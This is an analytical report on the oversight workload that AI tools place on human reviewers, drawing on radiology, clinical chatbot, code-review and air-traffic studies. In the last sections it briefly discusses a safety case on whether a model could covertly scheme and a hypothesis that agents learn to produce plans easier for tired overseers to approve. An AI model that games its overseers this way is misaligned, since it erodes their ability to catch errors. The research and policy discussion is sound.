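The result can differ when radiologists must do all their usual reading and then check the AI's marks. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) tested software that outlines possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Two radiologists at a Swiss hospital each read 100 brain scans with and without the software, about 40 days apart. There were 47 aneurysms in 37 of the patients, and the other 63 had none.

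| | Senior, alone | Senior, with AI | Junior, alone | Junior, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reading time | 89 s | 103 s | 107 s | 122 s |
| Aneurysms missed, out of 47 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Healthy patients given a false finding, out of 63 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 20 |

Both radiologists took about 15 seconds longer per scan with the AI, or roughly 25 minutes longer over 100 scans. Di Noto and colleagues attribute the extra time to the additional image and the false marks, which averaged 1.62 per scan. The software made about 162 false marks and 35 true ones, so only 18% of its marks were right. That percentage would probably be lower in ordinary practice, because only 1% to 5% of adults have an aneurysm.

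None of the changes in misses or false findings was statistically significant, but with 47 aneurysms the study could have detected only a large change, so it is weak evidence about whether the two radiologists missed more or fewer aneurysms. The study does provide good evidence that the tool slowed these two radiologists.

The AI might also have encouraged the radiologists to stop looking after finding one aneurysm, a known problem in radiology. The results don't show a consistent effect. In patients with several aneurysms, the junior radiologist missed six aneurysms when he worked alone and two with the AI. The senior radiologist missed three alone and four with the AI.

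Di Noto and colleagues argue that such a tool should find at least as many aneurysms as a senior radiologist. Theirs found 74%, while the senior radiologist found 87% without help. Their standard seems too strict, since a less sensitive tool can still help if it finds the aneurysms the radiologist tends to miss. A tool that finds only the obvious ones adds reading time with little benefit.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the opposite effect on time for the same task. With AI, average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136, and sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%. These readers were much slower without AI than the two in Switzerland, so they may have had more time to save. The least experienced readers gained most, finding every aneurysm with AI and 69% without it. But they also reported aneurysms in 34% of healthy patients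 with AI, compared with 19% without it. That increase could be due to chance, but if it is real, someone more senior would have to spend time correcting the extra false positives.

False flags seem to slow radiologists in emergency work too. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of software that detects bleeding in the brain. The median reading time was 1 minute 14 seconds longer for scans with a false flag. The researchers concluded that the delays might outweigh the benefits in a busy department where few scans show bleeding.

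However, radiologists also took 1 minute 5 seconds longer on scans where the software had missed a bleed, although they had no flag to dismiss. Part of the delay was therefore probably because some scans were difficult for both people and software. The study used the radiologists' own reports as the standard for judging the software, so it could not measure whether the radiologists made more errors.

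Some tools save time without a clear change in errors. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. One radiologist's time fell from 9 seconds to 3, while two others' hardly changed. Readers who take 3 seconds may be using the AI to confirm what they already see or following its advice, and average accuracy can't distinguish between the two if the AI is usually right.

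The instructions given to reviewers can also affect how an AI tool helps. Six radiologists in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* looked for tumours that had spread from the bowel to the liver. When they had to report every abnormality in the liver, the AI cut their median time from 38 seconds to 30. When they had to report only suspected tumours, it saved just one second, so measuring time alone would have shown almost no benefit. But they found 66.8% of the tumours with the AI and 62.5% without it, with no more false positives.

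### Doctors who oversee a diagnostic chatbot

A radiologist can look at the image and form her own opinion, but a doctor who checks a chatbot's diagnosis hasn't met the patient and has to work from the conversation and the chatbot's summary of it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this kind of review with g-AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms but leaves individual medical advice to a doctor. After each conversation, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The doctor can edit both before either sending the message or arranging a follow-up.

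Actors playing patients went through each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors rated the results.

Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. But reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a doctor needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and few doctors normally consult with patients by text.

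Saving time on each patient also doesn't guarantee the doctor a lighter day. In 400 minutes, she can see 20 patients if each consultation takes 20 minutes, or handle 33 if each review takes 12. If the clinic gives her 33, she is still busy for almost all of the 400 minutes, and she makes 13 more decisions a day about patients she hasn't spoken to.

The independent doctors rated the overall quality favourably in 68% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35% for the early-career doctors. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates the human clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. The ratings also combine the quality of g-AMIE's work with that of the review, so a good chatbot could be rated highly even if the reviewer contributed nothing.

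A comparison of the notes before and after editing showed that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. One reason is that g-AMIE left less to correct, since its first diagnosis was right in about 82% of cases. The independent doctors may also have wanted different things from a note than the reviewers did. The reviewers were better at correcting details that g-AMIE had made up, and the researchers' qualitative evaluation found that they did so consistently.

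Vedadi and colleagues hypothesize that g-AMIE's longer notes may have increased the mental load on reviewers. They interviewed seven reviewers, who also completed a modified NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and found that reviewing and editing took significant effort. Yet reviewers rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 75% and 65% for the two human groups. People can prefer a tool that makes them work harder, so studies need to measure workload separately from preference.

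### Code review

The software study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

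Human reviews became rarer, and fewer of them included written comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The decline seems more likely to have happened because reviewers had too many changes of every kind than because they were more lenient with AI code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments.

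He and colleagues counted pull requests per reviewer but did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, but that includes time when nobody was working on them. Gəruslu suggests using review time per AI-written item as a sign of mental strain, and notes that development tools rarely record such measures.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

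To see what the company's flat revert rate tells us about missed defects, suppose a fraction *p* of submitted changes contain a defect, reviewers catch a fraction *d* of those, and engineers later notice and revert a fraction *q* of the rest. The share of submitted changes that end up reverted is then

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *q*.

Very different situations can give the same result, as these invented figures show.

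| | Before AI | Better code, weaker review | Same code, weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a defect | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Changes that go in with a defect | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Of those, later reverted | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Changes reverted | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last column, twice as many defects get through, but the revert rate stays the same because engineers revert a smaller proportion of them. This could happen if fewer people understand the code well enough to notice a problem, or if engineers patch defects instead of reverting the change. Even in the middle column, three times as many changes would mean three times as many defects in the product.

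Bug fixes at the company give some reason for concern. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were making 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that developers were not especially likely to submit a fix in the same repository within one or two weeks of an AI-authored change, but this check is coarse because it doesn't show whether the fix touched the same files.

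The share of pull requests that the company merged also fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, although He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. Reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more experiments because these took so little effort to produce.

Direct studies of AI-written code give mixed results. He and colleagues cite research in which code written by AI agents needed more changes later, and a controlled experiment in which developers found AI-assisted code no harder to maintain. Neither result measures how many defects a reviewer missed.

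### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects usually merge changes by AI agents faster than changes by people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found this in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of the five agents it studied also received more comments than human authors did, which suggests that reviewers aren't simply approving AI code without checking it. Agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, so reviewers can discuss the changes and still finish quickly.

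*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people with no ownership of the code. People with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members, whereas the reverse was true when people worked without AI. This is worrying because outsiders are less likely to know how a change could break the rest of the project, so reviewing their changes is more useful.

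Projects seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their restructured code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. Skipping review of tests carries a risk, even though it looks safe because a faulty test can't crash the product directly. If a test doesn't check what it is supposed to, it may let later defects through, and reviewers who rely on it will have a false sense of security.

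Review is rarest for what *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls fleet operators, who seem to be people running many agents at once. The share of their pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from newer projects where review may never have been common. These open-source figures don't measure how many errors got through.

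### Approval rates for AI agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures. This may reflect approval fatigue, in which people faced with too many requests start to approve them automatically, but careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A careful user rejects all 50, along with 250 harmless requests she doesn't want. A tired user rejects 300 at random and stops only one or two of the harmful ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate alone can't show fatigue. To show it, researchers would need to find that people catch a smaller share of harmful requests as the number of prompts grows, while the requests stay equally hard to judge.

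The g-AMIE study shows that an approval rate can reveal little about the quality of reviewers' decisions. The reviewing doctors accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, often after editing them, but independent doctors rated the reviewers' decisions favourably in only 50% of cases. The reviewers accepted the same share of messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but the independent doctors rated at most 40% of those decisions favourably.

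### Workload and errors side by side

Two studies described earlier measured errors but not workload. One was of nurses given AI predictions, and the other was of conflict alerts in US air traffic control. The alerts came from conventional software, so the second study is only indirect evidence about AI assistants.

None of the studies in the table below found that workload and misses rose together, but this offers limited reassurance. Where workload clearly rose, the researchers either recorded too few errors to detect a moderate change, as in the research on brain aneurysms, or used an indirect measure of errors, such as reverted code. The best count of misses comes from MASAI, where workload fell. An empty cell means the study did not measure that outcome.

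| Study | Workload | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI mammography trial, Gommers and colleagues | Down: 44% fewer readings | Higher sensitivity; no significant change in interval cancers |
| Danish mammography screening, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* | Down: 33.5% less reading | More cancers found; fewer false positives |
| Brain aneurysms, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Down: 24% less reading time | Fewer misses; no overall change in false positives |
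| Liver tumours, *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* | Down when reporting every abnormality; little change when reporting only suspected tumours | Fewer misses when reporting only suspected tumours |
| Breast ultrasound, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* | Down: half the median reading time | No significant change |
| Diagnostic chatbot, Vedadi and colleagues | Down compared with a full consultation; slightly up compared with reviewing human clinicians | Better overall quality; edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved |
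| Brain aneurysms, Di Noto and colleagues | Up: about 15% more reading time | No significant change |
| Brain bleeds, *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* | Up on scans where the AI was wrong | |
| Code review, He and colleagues | Up: twice as many changes per reviewer | Flat revert rate; missed defects not counted |
| Nurses with AI predictions | | Fewer with correct predictions; more with misleading ones |
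| Air traffic conflict alerts | | No more losses of separation where false alerts were more common |

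## Rules and operating limits that protect reviewers' capacity

Studies of AI-assisted review don't show how much work a reviewer can take on before missing more errors. Air traffic services don't know the exact point for controllers either, but they set a limit and hold aircraft on the ground when forecast traffic would exceed it, a practice called air traffic flow management.

Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controller or small team. A sector's declared capacity is the number of aircraft that may enter it in a given period, usually an hour. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines this number as taking account of weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload, according to its draft *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026).

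### From workload to a traffic limit

EUROCONTROL calculates sector capacity with a computer simulation called CAPAN. Each simulated event, such as an aircraft entering the sector or two aircraft coming into conflict, triggers tasks for the controller. Each task has a set duration, and the durations are added up to give the minutes of work in each hour. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* puts a sector's capacity at 42 minutes of work per hour, or 70% of the hour. EUROCONTROL calls 32 to 41 minutes a heavy load and 42 or more an overload.

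The other 18 minutes cover recovery time and work that the simulation can't tie to an event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% by fine-tuning the simulation during its first studies and running real-time simulations alongside it. The figure therefore applies to this way of counting work and is not a general rule about how busy people can safely be.

The FAA's simplest method assumes that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time, a figure that came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. If aircraft spend an average of 6 minutes in a sector, the controller can handle 6 × 60 ÷ 36 = 10 at once. A newer FAA model adds up separate tasks and sets the limit at 90% of the available time. Brazil uses 40% to 60%, but there the percentage is the share of time a controller has for planning how to keep aircraft apart. The number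 of aircraft she can handle at once is

*N* = *φ* × *T* ÷ (*η* × *τ*),

where *φ* is that share, *T* the average time an aircraft spends in the sector, *η* the number of radio exchanges per aircraft and *τ* the length of each exchange. With 60%, 12 minutes and six exchanges of 9 seconds, the answer is eight.

In ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of workshop questions and answers, Vern Payne attributes the FAA's 90% limit to automation that relieves controllers of duties other than keeping aircraft apart. The difference from EUROCONTROL's 70% limit may also be partly due to what each model counts as work. The FAA's model counts scanning the screen as a task, while EUROCONTROL's leaves general monitoring in the uncounted 30%. The two limits may therefore leave a controller with about the same amount of actual slack.

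The same number of aircraft can also require very different amounts of work. Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, studied 14 sectors at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. The usual method drew a curve through the simulated workloads and set the limit at the traffic level where the curve crossed 70%, so easy hours counted as much as difficult ones. Flynn and colleagues discarded the points below the curve and drew a new curve through the rest, which lowered one sector's limit from 49 aircraft an hour to 42. They argued that controllers have to expect the harder traffic because they are responsible for safety.

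### When forecast traffic exceeds the limit

ICAO's rules require flow management wherever traffic "at times exceeds, or is expected to exceed, the declared capacity", as CANSO's *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit* (2026) quotes them. ICAO is considering a stricter version, planned for 2030. Countries would have to provide flow management for all controlled airspace and formally declare its capacity, according to ICAO's *Outcomes from ATFM & A-CDM/SG/16* (2026).

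In Europe, planning starts at least a week before the flights. According to Pierre (2025), in *ATFCM Operations Manual*, planners first try to raise capacity to meet demand, for example by redividing the airspace into sectors. When those options run out, they limit demand to the available capacity, if necessary by giving individual aircraft later departure times, known as slots. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, also describes slots as a last resort. The delayed aircraft waits at the airport, where it adds nothing to the workload in the full sector.

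This protection is expensive, with Flynn and colleagues putting the cost of delays to airlines at €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion a year at the time. The protection is also incomplete, because European limits don't affect flights that depart from outside the managed area and its neighbours, according to *ATFM Regulations*. Slots also work only if flights keep to them. In India, compliance rose from 77% in 2023 to 97% by 2025, according to ICAO.

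### The same limit at a review desk

Our reviewer has 400 minutes a day, and the AI tool sends her 80 items that take 6 minutes each. A 70% limit allows her 280 minutes of checking, enough for 46 items. The other 34 have to go to someone else, wait, or not be written. She was already over this limit before the tool arrived, when she had 320 minutes of work a day.

Nobody has shown that 70% is the right limit for reading drafts. The right limit depends on what the 6 minutes include. If they cover only the time a draft is open on the reviewer's screen, questions to authors, searches for sources and short rests have to fit into the remaining 30%. If the 6 minutes already include those things, 90% might be reasonable, and the limit would be 60 items. In the simple queueing model, the average wait would then be 54 minutes instead of 14.

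Flynn and colleagues' objection applies here too. If items take 7 minutes on the more difficult days, a cautious limit is 40 items rather than 46. A limit in minutes would be better, because a 50-page report would count for more than a two-page memo. The desk has an advantage over a control centre because most drafts can safely wait until tomorrow. A daily limit may therefore be enough unless some decisions have deadlines.

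The limit should start low when the tool is new. Payne similarly advised setting capacity conservatively when aircraft are allowed to fly more direct routes, which changes where conflicts arise, and raising it as controllers gain experience. When controllers at Maastricht began working a new sector over Luxembourg, managers held traffic to 75% of capacity and kept the limit for a while even after controllers said they could take more. For the desk, a limit of 75% would be 34 items instead of 46. By contrast, the software company described earlier set a target for output while the number of reviewers lagged behind.

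### What the rules on AI require

None of the main AI rules sets a maximum workload for the overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. A reviewer with 480 minutes of work in a 400-minute day may be aware of that tendency and still not have time to check every output properly. For some biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This doubles the review work, but there is no requirement to give reviewers the time to do it.

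Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't define it, and the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, requires a test of whether overseers can handle the workload.

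Neither applies yet to high-risk systems. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Aviation will get its own version of these rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the three-month consultation covered human factors, and a second proposal is due in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, guidance that will feed into later rules. EASA bases this work on the section of the AI Act that contains Article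 14. The duty to support overseers could get less attention because it is in Article 26, which belongs to the next section.

EASA (2026) summarised both documents for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It calls for "a clear and workable human role" and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that authorities ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" A proper answer would require evidence about workload, but the summary gives neither a limit nor a workload test. In slides on the proposal, EASA moves over-reliance into the human-factors objectives, which concern how people work with the system.

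EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This could increase the burden on reviewers, because it gives an organisation a reason to promise that a person will check everything instead of proving that the tool is reliable. An authority that accepts such a promise should ask how many items arrive, how long each takes to check and how many people are available to check them.

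Researchers have proposed more detailed requirements. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from EUROCONTROL, contains 165 of them and reports trials on three prototypes. One prototype is an assistant meant to reduce airport controllers' workload. It takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out some actions unless the controller vetoes them, but the veto is a safeguard only if the controller has time to consider each action. The requirements are a design aid and don't bind manufacturers.

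Medical guidance comes closest to requiring a test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each group of users perform every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The conditions should be "sufficiently realistic to represent actual conditions of use". For software that flags suspicious scans, this ought to mean testing with a full list of patients and the usual interruptions. But the guidance sets no workload limit, and such tests are mainly meant to find confusing designs. Fifteen users are far too few to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 85%.

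### Reducing the work on each item

An organisation that wants a limit will therefore have to set its own and find ways to stay within it. Our reviewer's workload has to fall from 480 minutes a day to 280.

**Shorter outputs** are an easy place to start, since the experiment on predicting student graduation showed that format alone can greatly change how long people take. But cutting the time for each of 80 items from 6 minutes to 5 would still leave a reviewer with 400 minutes of work. Cuts can also remove information the reviewer needs to judge an item, as when an agent's prompt shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. If the limit is on pages per item, authors may split one long report into three.

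**Batching** helps most when interruptions are frequent. If a reviewer loses 3 minutes to each of 20 interruptions a day, delivering the same questions in four batches would cut the loss from 60 minutes to 12. The evidence is mostly indirect. Radiologists read screening images efficiently in batches, but that doesn't show that they miss less. A question that arrives just after a batch may wait 100 minutes, which is too long for some decisions. A large batch may also tempt the reviewer to skim.

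**Stricter alert thresholds** reduce false alarms but increase misses, as Anthropic's two-stage filter did. Without them, reviewers may receive more alerts than they can handle. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. Those teams were in effect applying their own threshold when they decided which alerts to ignore.

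Conklin and colleagues propose an alert threshold that changes with the crew's workload. When a submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, its crew is busy and its exposure to hackers is low, so the system would hold back low-value alerts. During a routine communications session, the crew is less busy and exposure is higher, so the system would show more. The system would estimate workload and exposure separately because a crew can be overloaded when an attack is likely. At the consultancy, a busy week might justify fewer warnings about brochures, but not about footbridges.

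Conklin and colleagues haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that hiding more alerts from busy people could make them complacent. An attacker might also be able to hide a real alert by sending a flood of harmless ones to raise the crew's apparent load, so they exclude from the load estimate some signals that an attacker could influence.

**Triage** means giving the riskiest items the most attention. If our reviewer spends 8 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest items and 2 minutes on each of the other 60, the review takes 280 minutes. Conklin and colleagues suggest four levels: log the item without review, check its riskiest step, check everything, or pass it to specialists ashore when the submarine can reach them. The Swedish mammography trial is good evidence that triage can work.

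That trial still had at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and it used software developed for that one task. A general drafting tool may be much worse at flagging its own risky output. Triage also leaves reviewers with a higher proportion of difficult items, so the organisation should measure the time per item again after introducing it. Once nobody fully checks the low-risk items, the organisation can no longer claim that the tool's reliability doesn't matter because humans verify its output.

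### More reviewers, and rotation

With a second reviewer, the desk has 800 minutes for 480 minutes of work, an occupancy of 60%. If each reviewer has her own queue, the average wait in the simple model is 9 minutes. If they share one queue, it is about 3 minutes, because neither sits idle while items wait for the other. With either arrangement, though, each reviewer sees only half the reports, so she is less likely to notice that three of them rely on the same outdated dataset.

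Air traffic centres face a similar problem when they split a sector, because controllers then have to coordinate with one another. One participant at the ICAO workshop said that dividing the airspace at 29,000 feet had worked well at her centre. Most aircraft above that height were only passing through, so the controllers below could concentrate on climbing and crossing traffic without constant radio calls from those aircraft. This is one centre's experience, but it suggests dividing review work by type rather than simply by number.

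New reviewers also need training, often from people who are already overloaded. Payne notes that most capacity models assume a controller of average experience, and that supervisors adjust the limit on the day to suit the people on duty. A desk with two beginners should have a lower limit than one with two veterans.

Rotating reviewers helps with fading attention but doesn't reduce the total volume of work. EU aviation security rules normally allow a screener to review a continuous flow of X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes, followed by a break from the images of at least 10 minutes. Under the same rule, our reviewer would have only 267 minutes a day for checking. She could do other work during the breaks, but 20 minutes is too short for many reports, and she would have to find her place again after each break. Changing reviewers at the end of a report makes more sense,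 preferably with a short note about anything still in doubt.

### Slowing the tool when the queue grows

A limit on how many drafts may wait for review is the closest equivalent of a departure slot. Suppose the drafting tool stops producing new reports when 20 are waiting, which is two hours of checking. If 80 drafts come in each day and 46 go out, the queue would reach 20 in about four hours. After that, analysts could start a new draft only when the reviewer finished one. The delay would give them a reason to write less and check their own work first.

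Aviation has long used such limits, which shows that they are practical but not how many errors they prevent in desk work. Analysts might also get round the limit by using a different AI tool or emailing drafts straight to the reviewer, much as flights from outside the managed area are not subject to European slots. The organisation therefore has to count all the review work that reaches her.

The order of the queue matters too. European planners normally give slots in the order in which flights are expected to reach the restricted airspace. This is fair to airlines, but at the consultancy it could leave a bridge calculation waiting behind a dozen brochures. Reserving a few places for urgent work would help, as long as authors can't label everything urgent. Slowing the tool suits only work that can wait. Delaying an alarm about a patient or an intruder would reduce the reviewer's load but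 put people in the danger she is there to prevent.

### Reviewing a random sample

Triage and stricter thresholds leave some output unread. The organisation can learn what this output contains through the regular sampling that Conklin and colleagues propose, but only if the sample is large enough to include some of its errors.

The chance that a random sample of *n* items contains at least one faulty item is

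1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the proportion of faulty items. Suppose 1,000 items a day go out unread and our reviewer checks 20 of them. If 1% are faulty, the chance that her sample contains a faulty one is 18% a day. If an update to the tool raises the proportion to 5%, the chance is 64% on the first day and over 99% within a week. She would therefore soon have evidence of a large deterioration, provided she recognised the errors, but might take months to notice a small one.

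At 6 minutes each, the 20 items take 120 minutes, nearly half of her 280. The organisation has to include this time in her limit from the start, or the sample will overload her. A smaller sample throughout the day would be safer than a large one that stops whenever she is busy, because a load-sensitive system hides the most from her when the queue is long.

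## Should added workload count as a loss of safety?

With a 70% limit on our reviewer's checking time, her employer pays her for two hours a day when she isn't checking items. The employer will accept that cost more readily if losing those two hours would make the work less safe, not just more tiring. The argument that losing them would reduce safety has three premises.

1. The organisation relies on a reviewer to catch the tool's errors.
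2. A reviewer needs spare capacity to catch errors reliably.
3. The tool uses up some of that capacity.
4. The tool therefore makes the work less safe, unless something else compensates.

The first premise holds wherever human review is part of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The evidence about that review may be thin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Part of the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The external reviewers found no case studies or data to support this and gave counterexamples. In 2012, faulty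 code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million, although nobody had hidden anything. The premise fails for tools whose safety doesn't depend on anyone checking them, such as one that sorts holiday photographs, and for those tools extra work is only a staffing matter.

The second premise has indirect support from experiments on divided attention, but nobody has established how much spare capacity a reviewer needs. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions by AI agents, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20% from the 65th. When the reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automatic filter sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest, 42%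 got through, including those the filter had wrongly allowed. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and no real reviewers took part.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the tool, since AI freed radiologists' time in the Swedish mammography trial. But a tool can use more of a reviewer's capacity than the time spent with it suggests. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* reports that programmers who had used AI to read code still reacted more slowly in a later quiz without it, and interprets this as a sign of higher workload. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks, says that people often do unseen work to repair misunderstandings and disruptions that AI causes.

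### Three views of what counts

People who accept all three premises can still disagree about when lost capacity becomes lost safety. On the recording view, any significant increase in a reviewer's work reduces safety, and someone has to record and justify it even if it proves worthwhile. US nuclear plants do something similar when they replace analogue equipment with digital. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, engineers ask whether a change affects how people notice a problem, assess it, plan a response or carry it out (NEI 2020). Added difficulty or a slower response can be an adverse effect. If it is, the change needs a fuller evaluation.

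Control-room designers already have to justify what they automate and what monitoring they leave to people. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) wants nuclear regulators to apply the same discipline to AI that helps them review safety documents, by asking "how is the oversight burden justified?" His main concern is automation bias, and he treats workload as one contributor to it.

On the outcome view, extra work counts as a loss of safety only if reviewers catch fewer errors or more harm follows. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies an outcome test to an AI system that helps people evaluate tenders. The limit for inconsistent decisions, set in advance, was 5%. The observed rate was 2.8%, so the study concluded that the organisation could safely adopt the system. But if people defer to the AI, their decisions may become more consistent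 without becoming more accurate.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) give the outcome view some support in *Human factors and folk models*. They object to explaining performance by inferred states of mind such as complacency, because nobody can prove such explanations wrong and people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They prefer to measure what people do. Workload is less open to this objection when researchers measure it in minutes or missed signals than by questionnaire. But Dekker has also attacked error counts, on which the outcome view depends. In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, he points out that one can "prove" by counting errors that doctors are 7,500 times less safe than gun owners. A count of missed errors similarly means little without the number of items reviewed and the harm each miss could do.

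On the margin view, losing spare capacity counts as a loss of safety even before any error appears, as it does in aircraft certification when a failure adds to the pilots' work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act faster than people can review, can exist long before a failure gets through. *Position* (2026), a paper on how much people must understand to oversee AI, sets a threshold instead. It argues that oversight is empty below a minimum level of understanding, because the operator can no longer work out what the system was trying to do when something goes wrong.

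Mitchell and colleagues are close to the margin view, although their concern is broader than workload. They argue that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the attention, judgement and skill the job requires. They also describe how this could make the agents worse. If a tired overseer approves a fluent plan without reading it properly, and the developer treats that approval as a success in training, later versions may produce plans that are easier to approve but no better. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for lost ability comes from quite different tasks, such as writing essays with AI.

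The recording and margin views differ when a reviewer has plenty of slack. If a tool raises her occupancy from 30% to 45%, her work grows by half, and on the recording view someone must justify the increase. On the margin view little is lost, because more than half her day is still free. The views also differ if her employer cuts the time allowed for her work because the tool seems fast. Her margin then shrinks even though the tool has added no work. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) calls this a "time compression ratchet". Managers see AI draft a safety analysis in minutes and cut the time for the whole job, for example from 40 hours to 24, then cut it again because the result looks no worse.

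### When the tool catches more than the load costs

A tool that adds work may still improve safety by catching errors the reviewer would have missed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 20% × 30% = 6%, so together they find 94%. This assumes the person still finds 80% when working with the AI.

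How far could the person's performance fall before the tool did more harm than good? Let *u* be the reviewer's catch rate without the tool, *t* the share of errors the tool finds, and *c* the share of the tool's misses that the reviewer still catches. If she acts on every error the tool finds, the two together do at least as well as she did alone when

*t* + (1 − *t*) × *c* ≥ *u*, or *c* ≥ (*u* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*).

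If *u* is 80% and *t* is 70%, the arrangement is safer than before as long as *c* is more than a third, so the reviewer could become much worse at finding what the tool missed without any loss of safety.

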